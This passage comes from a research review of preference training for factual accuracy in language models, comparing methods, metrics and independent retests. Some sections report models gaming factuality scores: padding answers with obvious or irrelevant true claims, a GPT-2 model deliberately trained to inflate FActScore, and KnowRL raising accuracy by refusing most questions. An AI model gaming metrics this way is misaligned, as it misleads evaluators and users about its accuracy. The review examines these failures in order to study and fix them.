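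For biographies, this fits Lin and colleagues' explanation of their pilot study. It also implies that a model can learn to omit details it has not learned if the chosen answers omit them, which is the reasoning behind FENCE's deletions. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found a similar effect even for facts that the model had seen in pretraining but stored poorly. Training on these facts lowered accuracy by 5% to 10%. Their theoretical analysis shows how a model can learn to ignore the subject's name and give a generic, plausible answer.

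But a learned habit of guessing may not fully explain the damage. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced it with newer Qwen and Llama models, which lost about 15 points of accuracy on facts they had known. The researchers then taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. If the harm came only from practice at answering unfamiliar questions, both sets should have done similar damage.

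With a million invented facts, realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while random codes lowered it by no more than 4. In a test with 10,000 facts that also included partly realistic names, the drop grew steadily, from 2.1 points to 10.3, the more closely the model's internal representation of the names resembled that of real cities. New facts therefore seem to interfere with old facts about similar things. If so, correcting the biography of one obscure botanist could make the model less accurate about others.

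In Lin and colleagues' pilot study, DPO did far more damage than SFT, although DPO's reference model might be expected to make it less harmful. The reference model plays a similar role to the penalty Kaplan and colleagues used to keep a model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself, which cut the loss from 15 points to 2. Gekhman and colleagues tested only SFT and left DPO to future work.

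The harm also seems smaller in long answers. In *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025), Gong, Huang and Liang trained Llama-3.1-8B on either known or unknown facts. On short questions, accuracy was 40.3% after training on known facts and 28.3% after training on unknown ones. On biographies, the FActScores were 58.3 and 55.5 respectively. This smaller gap makes the one-point gain from FENCE's deletions less surprising.

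### CLAIR: revising answers to general questions

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested corrected pairs on general tasks. In their method, CLAIR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes an answer and GPT-4-turbo revises it with as few changes as possible, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The revision is the chosen answer and the original is the rejected one. In one example, the original answer at one point counts two Paris restaurants in a table that lists three, and the revision corrects the number.

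They compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. In one, Llama-3 wrote two answers and GPT-4-turbo picked the better. Another took ranked answers by other models from the existing UltraFeedback dataset. In the third, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answer from scratch, to test whether CLAIR's benefit comes only from using a stronger writer. CLAIR's revisions changed more of the answer than the word "minimal" suggests. The two answers in a CLAIR pair shared 43% of their distinct words or word pieces, compared with 39% for two samples from Llama-3 and 24% when GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answer from scratch.

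The choice of loss function turned out to matter as much as the pairs. DPO can lower its loss even while the chosen answer becomes less probable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' alternative, APO-zero, treats the two answers separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(r_c)+\sigma(r_r)$$

Here *r_c* and *r_r* are the rewards for the chosen and rejected answers, and the DPO loss depends on their difference. If training moves the chosen reward to 1 and the rejected reward to −1, the difference is 2 and the DPO loss is 0.13. If the rewards are −1 and −3 instead, both answers have become less probable, but the difference and the DPO loss are the same. APO-zero gives the first outcome a loss of −0.46 and the second −0.22, so it favours the first, in which the model learns to produce the chosen answer. This matters for corrected pairs because the model is initially unlikely to produce the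 revised text, whereas it wrote the rejected text itself.

The table shows the gain in points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure is the best result from 18 checkpoints saved during training.

| Source of pairs | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, June version | APO-zero, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples from Llama-3, ranked | 4.00 | 5.20 | 4.65 | 5.35 |
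| Other models' answers, ranked | 1.10 | 4.30 | 0.80 | 4.65 |
| CLAIR revisions | 0.55 | 5.05 | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| Chosen answer written afresh by GPT-4-turbo | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

With APO-zero, CLAIR did better than ranking Llama-3's own samples on both versions, though by only 0.6 points on the August one. With DPO, ranking did clearly better on the June version and about as well on the August one. Using each method's best checkpoint inflates every score, but the averages over all 18 checkpoints show much the same pattern. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, ranking did slightly better than CLAIR even with APO-zero.

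The last row is good evidence for revising an answer instead of replacing it. GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen text in both cases, yet its fresh answers made Llama-3 worse under both losses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant differences between the chosen and rejected answers, which the model can learn instead of what makes one answer better. A fresh answer can also include more facts that Llama-3 has not learned than a revision of its own text would, and this could contribute to the decline.

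MixEval-Hard covers maths, reasoning and short factual questions, so it doesn't test whether CLAIR would make biographies more accurate. Correction alone may have trailed ranking in Xie and colleagues' comparison partly because they trained with ordinary DPO. With that loss, CLAIR's revisions had no clear advantage over ranked samples on MixEval-Hard.

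## Do verified pairs teach accuracy or only shorter answers?

Verified pairs can teach both accuracy and brevity. When researchers rank answers by factual precision alone, the winner is often the answer with fewer claims, so the model may learn only to write less. Researchers who kept the two answers in each pair similar in length or number of claims still got more accurate models, and those models made more correct claims than before. In one case, though, readers would probably have liked the answers less, possibly because they included true but irrelevant statements.

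### How saying less raises precision

Suppose an answer makes 30 claims and 24 are supported, so its precision is 0.80. Deleting a claim with a 70% chance of being true raises the precision on average, as does deleting any other claim that is less reliable than the rest. A model that keeps deleting such claims ends up with only the few most likely to be true, even if most of the claims it deleted were also true.

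Ranking sampled answers by precision has the same bias. If one biography of Elin Tarvas stops after her profession and birthplace while another goes on to her teachers and prizes, the short one will usually rank higher. Ranking by confidence can have this bias too. Chen and colleagues found that ACPO tended to choose Phi-3's shorter answers.

DPO can then learn the difference in length instead of the difference in accuracy. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) was the first study of this problem in DPO. In its experiments on two sets of human preferences, the trained models became wordier. Training on factuality pairs is more likely to make answers shorter. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO's loss is sensitive to length. One reason is that an answer's log-probability is a sum with one term per word,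 so a long answer can move the loss more than a short one.

Shorter answers are not always worse. After training with FactTune-FS, Llama-1 made fewer claims per biography, but the number of correct claims rose slightly. Precision alone can't distinguish this improvement from merely stopping early, so the number of correct claims matters too.

### Why longer answers contain more errors

Length can change precision even when the model stays the same. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500, so the error rate rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. For descriptions of other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

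Zhao and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that early mistakes cause later ones, by changing a fact in the first sentence of each biography, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and letting GPT-4o continue. The rest of the text had a precision of 91.2% after a false opening and 90.8% after the original one. An unsupported claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported, but did not affect the claims after that.

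A model might also become less accurate as the text it has already written gets longer. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write about a person's early life at various lengths and then add 200 words about the person's career. The precision of the career section hardly changed, at 92.5% after about 100 words and 92.3% after about 400.

Precision did depend on how much the model had to write about one topic. Zhao and colleagues compared 400-word texts on a single topic with 400-word texts split between two topics, and splitting raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points. They attribute this to "facts exhaustion", in which the model uses its most reliable facts first and then falls back on less certain ones.

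These experiments used only GPT-4o, which makes few errors. Still, they show that a model could improve its precision by several points just by learning to stop sooner.

### A score that counts missing detail

F1@K makes very short answers less attractive. If an answer has *T* claims and *S* of them have support, then

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

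Here *P* is precision and *R_K* is recall. An answer with no supported claims scores 0. For each kind of prompt, Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims per answer across all the models. The table compares two answers with *K* set to 20.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 9 of 10 | 24 of 30 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 9/20 = 0.45 | 1, since 24 is more than 20 |
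| F1@20 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The short answer scores higher on precision but the long one scores higher on F1@20, so a preference pair made from these answers would teach the model to prefer either shorter or longer answers, depending on the score used to rank them.

Until an answer has *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K=\frac{2S}{T+K}$$

An extra claim therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the short answer above, that threshold is 30%. To raise the same answer's precision, a claim would need a chance above 90%. F1@K thus discourages a model from saying too little, but it also encourages some guessing.

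The choice of *K* can change which answer scores higher. With *K* at 10, the short answer scores 0.90 and the long one still scores 0.89. Amatya and colleagues found that changing *K* could move the score of identical answers by more than 0.1.

### Training on F1@K

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) used this score to label training data. It builds on KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), a relative of DPO that trains on single answers labeled good or bad instead of on pairs. An answer is good if its F1@100 is above 0.75. A second loss applies the same idea to each sentence, which is good only if all its claims have support. The model trains for three rounds and writes new answers before each one. The training data also includes ordinary preference data to keep the model helpful.

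The test used LongFact questions with an added request for as many details as possible. Precision and F1@100 are percentages.

| Model | Precision, before → after | Claims, before → after | F1@100, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 77.4 → 79.6 | 66.8 → 135.1 | 61.7 → 86.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 74.4 → 78.3 | 81.5 → 106.7 | 66.9 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.9 → 78.5 | 121.5 → 132.6 | 80.0 → 87.3 |

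Gemma improved its F1@100 by 25 points mainly by writing twice as much. Its unsupported claims also rose, from roughly 15 to 28 per answer. Llama-3 already made more than 100 claims per answer, so it had less to gain from extra detail, and its precision rose by more than 6 points. (The paper's printed formula counts all claims towards recall, including unsupported ones, but its results fit the standard formula.)

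The sentence labels seem to have protected Gemma's precision. After one round of training on ordinary preference data alone, precision was 69.9%. Adding labels for whole answers raised it to 73.3%, and adding sentence labels raised it to 78.4%. On topics missing from the training data, the factuality labels still raised F1@100, but by 4 points instead of 7.

Huang and Chen could also control the balance between accuracy and detail. They labelled some answers by precision and others by recall, and changing the mix moved the model steadily between the two.

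Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, let the user choose what share of a biography's claims should be correct, such as 90%. To make training examples, they deleted the claims to which Mistral-7B assigned the lowest confidence until the rest reached the target. After SFT on these examples, 12.6% of biographies met the 90% target, up from 5.5%. For a target of 100%, the share rose from zero to 23.6%. Stating the target in the prompt without training did not help.

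Online reinforcement learning faces the same trade-off. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a common failure was that the model avoided errors by giving brief, uninformative answers. A reward based on the number of claims made the answers longer again but raised the risk of hallucination. The researchers also tried rewarding answers that a language model judged more informative than the original model's. This did little to increase the number of claims, possibly because the judge preferred short, accurate answers to long ones full of errors.

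### Matching the number of claims

A more direct remedy is to pair only answers that contain similar amounts of information. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, did this for summaries of hospital stays, with the patient's records in the prompt. In their method, VERI-DPO, Llama-3.1-8B writes eight summaries for each prompt. A checker then labels every claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the records, and each summary receives the score

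$$U=n_{\text{sup}}-3\,n_{\text{con}}-0.5\,n_{\text{not}}+0.25\min(n,12)-\text{penalties}$$

where *n* is the total number of claims and the other three counts are for the three labels. The penalties are for repetition and for comments about the summary itself.

Two summaries can form a pair if their scores differ by at least 2 and their claim counts by at most six. The chosen summary can have at most two claims labelled as contradicted, and the rejected summary must have at least one claim that the checker marks as contradicted by a wide margin. These rules produced 1,513 pairs.

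Liu and colleagues then ranked summaries for the same prompts without the controls. They used only the average score per claim, with no credit for coverage, no penalties and no matching of claim counts. The chosen summaries averaged 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones, compared with 0.1 more when the controls were in place.

They trained models on both sets, and on randomly ordered pairs for comparison. GPT-4o judged the results, averaged over three training runs.

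| Training pairs | Contradicted claims | Supported claims per summary | Duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 10.2% | 11.6 | 0.084 |
| Ranked, without controls | 8.6% | 12.4 | 0.090 |
| Ranked, with controls | 7.4% | 13.1 | 0.018 |

Even without the controls, the model trained on verified pairs made fewer contradicted claims and slightly more supported ones than the model trained on random pairs. This is the clearest evidence that verified pairs teach more than brevity. The controls improved both numbers and greatly reduced repetition. Since Liu and colleagues removed several controls at once, these improvements can't be attributed to matching the claim counts alone.

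The main VERI-DPO model also did better than the untrained one. By GPT-4o's count, contradicted claims fell from 11.6% to 6.4%, while supported claims rose from 12.0 to 14.6 per summary. Two domain researchers compared summaries from the two models without knowing which was which. They judged VERI-DPO's more faithful in 56 of 100 assessments and the untrained model's in 18.

The improvement was much smaller on 1,000 patients from a newer version of the hospital's database. Contradicted claims fell from 11.2% to 10.2%, with about ten claims per summary in both cases.

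The checker was poor at judging single claims. In a development test, only about 29% of the claims it marked as contradicted by a wide margin were actually contradicted. It could still be useful for ranking whole summaries because the gaps within pairs were large. By the checker's count, the chosen summaries averaged 0.5 contradicted claims and the rejected ones averaged 4.8. Biographies are a harder test because the model has to write them from memory.

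### Matching length, and what it misses

Chen and colleagues, a different team from ACPO's, matched answers by length in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions. In the SFT stage, the model wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions and learned to imitate the one with the highest VeriScore precision.

For DPO, the model wrote ten answers to each of about 4,000 other questions. The researchers took the pair with the largest difference in precision, provided that the difference was more than 0.1 and the lengths *l_c* and *l_r* of the chosen and rejected answers satisfied

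$$\left|1-\frac{l_c}{l_r}\right|\le 0.1$$

If the rejected answer had 300 words, the chosen one could have 270 to 330. The team dropped questions with no suitable pair, which left 3,700 pairs. In a separate run, it followed SFT with online reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

The table shows averages over six tests. The team reports detail level instead of F1@K because they consider *K* a "semi-arbitrary constant". The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to the untrained model's.

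| Training | Precision | Detail level | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then online training | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

SFT had no length rule, and it reduced the detail level by a quarter. DPO with length-matched pairs brought the detail level back above its starting point and raised precision by 22.8 points over the untrained model. The model had therefore not gained its precision by leaving things out. (Amatya and colleagues' smaller retest of the online method did not reproduce its gains.)

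But GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's answers only 37.8% of the time. The win rate was 48.3% on biographies and just 30.1% on a set of especially hard questions, even though precision on the hard questions rose from 22.2% to 50.9%. These answers had improved a great deal by every measure based on counting claims, so something that claim counts don't capture must have got worse.

### True claims that do not answer the question

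Chen and colleagues' experiments with online training suggest what it was. Their reward for an answer in the required format is

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu W$$

The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is a check on relevance and general quality. *W* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. Changing the weights λ and μ gave these averages over the six tests:

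| Reward | Precision | Supported / unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 / 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 / 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 / 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 / 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 / 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail raised both detail and precision here, although it would normally be expected to lower precision because longer answers contain more errors. The win rate fell. The researchers found general statements in the answers that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" answered that he was an immigration attorney, admitted to having few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. That answer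 has high precision and plenty of detail, and it would do well on F1@K.

The DPO pairs were also ranked by precision without any check on relevance, so they may have taught the same habit. This makes the comparison with online training uneven. With a reward for precision only, online training had a win rate of 43.5%, about 6 points above DPO, and adding the relevance term to the reward raised it by another 11 points. Most of the difference in win rate therefore came with the relevance check, which researchers could also use to filter DPO pairs.

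Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Core* that such padding can inflate a score. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write biographies full of obvious statements, such as that the subject is a person. It got a FActScore of 82.2%, while Mistral-7B, a far more capable model, got 54.0% with normal biographies.

Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before checking them. It weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only the obvious facts, then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. With this filter, GPT-2's score fell to 0.68%, while Mistral's normal biographies lost only 4 points.

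Jiang and colleagues trained their models to cheat, but irrelevant claims also appear in normal use. In their retest, Amatya and colleagues found such claims in about two fifths of the long answers from each method that still produced long answers.

### Checklists for each question

An answer can be long and make many claims but still omit what the user needs. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate checklist, or rubric, for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft one, and a third model merges the drafts into a list of required and optional points. An answer's coverage score includes up to 0.8 for the share of required points it covers. Optional points can add up to 0.2, but only if the answer covers all the required ones.

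A checklist for Elin Tarvas might require her nationality, profession, birth, education and main work. An answer with four of these would score 0.64, and adding true facts about moss would not raise that score.

Wang and colleagues used the checklists as rewards in online training. Their accuracy reward was 1 for an answer with no unsupported sentences and 0 for any other. Each cell below shows the percentage of error-free answers, the coverage score and the number of claims.

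| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4 / 0.459 / 16.0 | 20.6 / 0.364 / 19.4 |
| Accuracy only | 41.2 / 0.334 / 11.7 | 51.2 / 0.163 / 8.6 |
| Accuracy, detail and relevance | 30.8 / 0.418 / 19.9 | 49.6 / 0.223 / 8.9 |
| Accuracy and checklist | 25.8 / 0.480 / 23.0 | 49.9 / 0.457 / 17.3 |
| Accuracy, checklist and relevance | 27.3 / 0.499 / 24.9 | 38.2 / 0.461 / 17.8 |
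| Checklist only | 9.7 / 0.546 / 36.0 | 14.9 / 0.528 / 34.5 |

With a reward for accuracy alone, the DeepSeek model's claim count and checklist coverage both fell by more than half. Adding the checklist to the reward nearly tripled coverage, with almost no loss of accuracy. Qwen lost more accuracy, keeping only about 4 of the 20 points it had gained in error-free answers. Wang and colleagues prefer the version that also includes relevance, partly because it did better on creative writing and other tasks outside the training data.

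The third row adapts Chen and colleagues' reward but uses the stricter accuracy term, so it isn't a direct test of their method. The results also provide little evidence about biographies written from memory, because the share without any error stayed near zero under every reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how little the original models had learned about the subjects. The checklist score could also be used to rank sampled answers for DPO, in which case irrelevant padding wouldn't help an answer win.

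### What injected-error pairs avoid

Swapping details in a finished answer avoids most of these problems. Answer C and its damaged copy each make nine claims about Elin Tarvas, on the same subjects and in the same order. Because *T* is the same for both, the original scores higher on precision and on F1@K for any *K*. The model also can't distinguish the two by length, coverage or relevance.

This holds only if the editor replaces details without adding or removing any. The invented context in Lakara and colleagues' summaries tends to make the rejected version longer. DPO could then teach the model to prefer shorter answers, as it can with verified pairs. Mishra and colleagues' experiment had the opposite problem, because the damaged discharge instructions could be much shorter than the originals.

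Rewriting the whole answer, as in KnowTuning, can also introduce a difference in style. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) studied this with short answers to questions about documents the model had trained on. The chosen answers were prepared reference answers and the rejected ones were the model's own. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer was also correct, so only the style differed. Ordinary DPO on these pairs did not improve accuracy.

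They reverse the pairs that differ only in style and weight them just enough to cancel the style signal. If two of every five pairs have a factual difference and three differ only in style, each reversed pair gets a weight of 2/3, since 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. This improved accuracy. Removing the style-only pairs would not be enough, because the remaining pairs also differ in style.

When an injected-error pair differs only in a city and a date, the two answers are similar in style, but they also cover the same details, so the pair can't show the model when to leave one out. Verified pairs can teach this, since the better of two sampled answers may be better because it doesn't mention where the person died.

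## Do the reported gains hold up when others retest them?

The reported gains hold up only partly. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five factuality methods, and none fully matched its published results. On a shared test, none clearly beat the untrained model. But the retest was small and its scorer was noisy, and other teams that trained on verified pairs have mostly seen gains. Nobody appears to have retested a method built on injected errors.

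### Each method in its original setting

Of the five methods, only FLAME uses verified DPO pairs. FactAlign labels single answers. Chen and colleagues' reasoning method, KnowRL and FAITH all use online reinforcement learning, and the last two learn from short questions with known answers. The table shows gains in points unless marked otherwise.

| Method and measure | Published | Retest |
|---|---|---|
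| FLAME, FActScore on biographies | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, win rate for helpfulness | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, released Llama-3 model, F1@100 | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign, retrained Gemma-2B, F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model, accuracy on short questions | +2.6 | +3.7 |
| Chen and colleagues' online method, precision on biographies | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FAITH, precision on short questions | +1.2 | +0.3 |

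KnowRL's result held up when retested only because its accuracy score leaves out refusals. After training, the model refused 93% of 500 questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

Amatya and colleagues retested FactAlign without the ordinary preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in, and found no improvement. Huang and Chen's own run without that data did not improve either, so Gemma's large gain depended on more than the factuality labels. The retest of Chen and colleagues' method ran for only a tenth of the original training steps, so it is weak evidence about the full version.

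### FLAME at full size

Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME on Llama-2-70B, the model Lin and colleagues used. The win rates below are against the model in the second row.

| Training | FActScore, published | FActScore, retest | Win rate, published | Win rate, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.7 | 53.9 | 27.1% | 26.1% |
| SFT, then DPO for helpfulness | 42.3 | 51.6 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 49.5 | 54.6 | 29.1% | 19.3% |
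| FLAME | 47.9 | 54.2 | 51.2% | 37.7% |

In Amatya and colleagues' retest, FLAME's gain over standard training on biographies was less than half the published gain. They count the result as reproduced because FLAME scored 54.2, above the published 47.9. But every model scored higher in the retest, even the one with plain SFT, so the gain over standard training is a fairer measure. On other fact-seeking instructions, the gain shrank from 7.1 points to 2.5. On a third set of prompts, FAVA, a 6-point gain became a 0.6-point loss.

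In both experiments, the DPO stage made the factuality-aware SFT model slightly less accurate, probably because most of the pairs reward helpfulness. FLAME's verified pairs may have limited that loss. In the retest, the ordinary SFT model lost 2.3 points after DPO for helpfulness, while FLAME's own SFT model lost 0.4 after DPO on FLAME's mixture. However, the two runs started from different models, so the difference may not be due entirely to the pairs.

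The drop in helpfulness began before DPO. Factuality-aware SFT lowered the win rate from 26.1% to 19.3%, whereas Lin and colleagues had reported a small rise. Lin and colleagues released neither their code nor their reward models, and the version of GPT-4 that judged their answers is no longer available, so Amatya and colleagues had to use their own reward models and a newer judge. A single training run can't show whether those substitutions caused the drop.

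### Five methods on the same model

For the shared test, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and scored the answers with VeriScore, using web searches as evidence. They used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The table covers 490 biographies. The last two columns show the scores after a language model filtered out claims irrelevant to the prompt.

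| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, filtered | F1@20, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| Chen and colleagues' online method | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

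FAITH had the highest precision because it answered in about three words. Among the methods that still wrote biographies, the only significant improvement was a 0.017 rise in filtered F1@20 for Chen and colleagues' method. The improvement was no longer significant when *K* changed from 20 to 23.

FLAME made about four fewer claims per biography than the untrained model but was no more precise. On 248 other fact-seeking prompts, its precision was 0.621, versus 0.618 for the untrained model. Its DPO stage added 0.4 points of precision on biographies and 2.7 on the other prompts, but neither gain was significant.

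This retest only loosely tested FLAME's central idea, which is to avoid training a model on unfamiliar facts. Amatya and colleagues reused the SFT data from their 70B experiment, so the 8B model learned from answers by Llama-2-70B and by people instead of its own. The training also failed to raise the factuality reward that FLAME uses to rank pairs. After adjusting for answer length, the trained model's answers scored slightly below the untrained model's.

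The other limits apply to all five methods. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, on one 8-billion-parameter model, with small adapters and generally less training than in the original papers. With only one run per method, we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

### How much the scorer matters

FLAME can score better or worse than the untrained model depending on the scorer. Its precision on biographies was 1.3 points lower than the untrained model's before the relevance filter and 1.1 points higher after it, though neither difference was significant.

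Without the filter, padding can score very well. One answer about the garden designer Diego Suarez only described garden designers in general but received a factuality reward of 0.93 out of 1. For the methods that wrote long answers, filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the other prompts.

Changing the evidence had a larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points. The Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. FLAME again moved from below the untrained model to above it, but not significantly. FLAME may score better against Wikipedia because Lin and colleagues designed it around a checker that uses Wikipedia.

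*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) points to the same weakness, citing an earlier finding that verdicts depend on which source of facts the evaluator receives. The short snippets in web results can also contain too little information to settle a claim. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a newer scorer, FaStFact, that collects longer pieces of each document for this reason.

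To see how often VeriScore was wrong, two of the researchers judged whether the web evidence supported each of the same 300 claims, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims. Where they agreed, their judgments matched VeriScore's for 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If those rates held for all claims, the untrained model's precision on biographies would be about 0.57 instead of 0.35. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the claims on which the two researchers disagreed.

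The relevance filter was also too strict. The researchers agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the drops in precision after filtering are probably overstated. Either kind of error would affect the ranking of the methods only if it were more common for some methods than for others.

When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them, so repeating a measurement can change the result. A difference of one or two points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better without repeated scoring and a significance test.

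### The conflict with Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues used the same Llama model and reported that SFT followed by DPO raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 46.6%. Amatya and colleagues retested only the online method that uses the same SFT stage, not this DPO run.

The results differ most on the effect of SFT. Chen and colleagues reported that SFT alone raised precision from 25.9% to 36.5%. Using the same released training data, Amatya and colleagues measured 35.1% before SFT and 35.3% after it. They also shortened the online training, but that can't explain the difference because online training came after SFT.

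One possible cause is the evaluation. Both teams used VeriScore, yet their scores for the same untrained model differ by nine points. Some of the gap may arise because Chen and colleagues tested biographies of 183 people and Amatya and colleagues tested 490. The retest also limited answer length, which could explain why the untrained model made about 20 supported claims per answer on other fact-seeking prompts, compared with 31 in Chen and colleagues' test.

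The form of the answers differed too. Chen and colleagues trained the model to reason before answering but compared it with an untrained model that answered directly, so their gain combines the effects of reasoning and better training data. Reasoning alone would probably not have helped, since two existing reasoning models averaged 10 and 13 points lower in precision than comparable non-reasoning models. In the retest, the trained model used the required format in only 83% of biographies and 60% of the other long answers, so it may not have fully learned to answer in the new way.

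The training data could explain why DPO had a much larger effect in Chen and colleagues' study than in FLAME. All of Chen and colleagues' pairs were ranked by accuracy, compared with fewer than one in five in Lin and colleagues' original FLAME mixture.

Irrelevant claims probably explain part of Chen and colleagues' gain, since GPT-4o usually preferred the untrained model's answers to the DPO model's. But filtering out such claims lowered the scores of the models in the retest by at most 7 points on biographies. Most of the DPO model's 21-point gain would therefore remain, unless it padded its answers much more heavily than those models did.

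The remaining difference is that Chen and colleagues trained all the model's weights. Amatya and colleagues did the same for their 70B version of FLAME, which beat standard training. They used adapters for the 8B models, which showed no clear gains. This fits the idea that the adapters limited what the models learned, but the two experiments differed in many other ways. Repeating the SFT stage with full training and scoring it both ways would test the idea and take fairly little compute. Until then, Chen and colleagues' DPO result is neither confirmed nor refuted.

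### Verified pairs as a baseline in other studies

Outside researchers have tested the older FactTune-FS recipe more often, because they use it as a baseline for their own methods. In Lin and colleagues' pilot study and the EVER and FENCE papers, it raised biography scores by 2.5 to 10 points over the untrained model. These gains are fairly convincing, since researchers have little reason to make a rival method look good.

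Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) found almost no gain in one such test, reported in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*. They trained Llama-3-8B with the recipe and scored it on 183 biographies, after removing vague claims such as "She continues to influence and inspire new generations", which had inflated models' scores. Its precision was 31.9%, compared with 32.7% after SFT on Wikipedia text and 30.3% after SFT on the model's own samples. This experiment also used adapters, but adapters don't rule out large gains, since the team's own method used them and reached 45.3%.

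### DPO pairs against online training

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 study from Baidu, compares DPO and online training more directly. The researchers designed its method, KLCF, for online training, but they also used its scoring to build DPO pairs. They started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For each of about 13,000 questions, they sampled eight answers and paired the best with the worst.

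They ranked the answers by FActScore, checked against a 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and separately by KLCF's own reward. That reward combines how well an answer covers a checklist of verified facts that the original model had been able to produce with a small trained model's estimate of how likely the answer's claims are to be true. They also used each score as a reward for online training.

The next table shows FActScore on 500 biographies and three measures on 250 LongFact questions, all in per cent. Recall reaches 100 per cent at 64 supported claims, and the win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4.1 preferred to the starting model's.

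| Training | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.7 | 76.0 | 40.3 | – |
| DPO, FActScore | 53.0 | 76.5 | 40.7 | 47.2 |
| Online, FActScore | 57.6 | 78.0 | 40.6 | 29.6 |
| DPO, KLCF reward | 54.9 | 77.9 | 43.2 | 56.9 |
| Online, KLCF reward | 55.7 | 78.3 | 66.8 | 79.3 |

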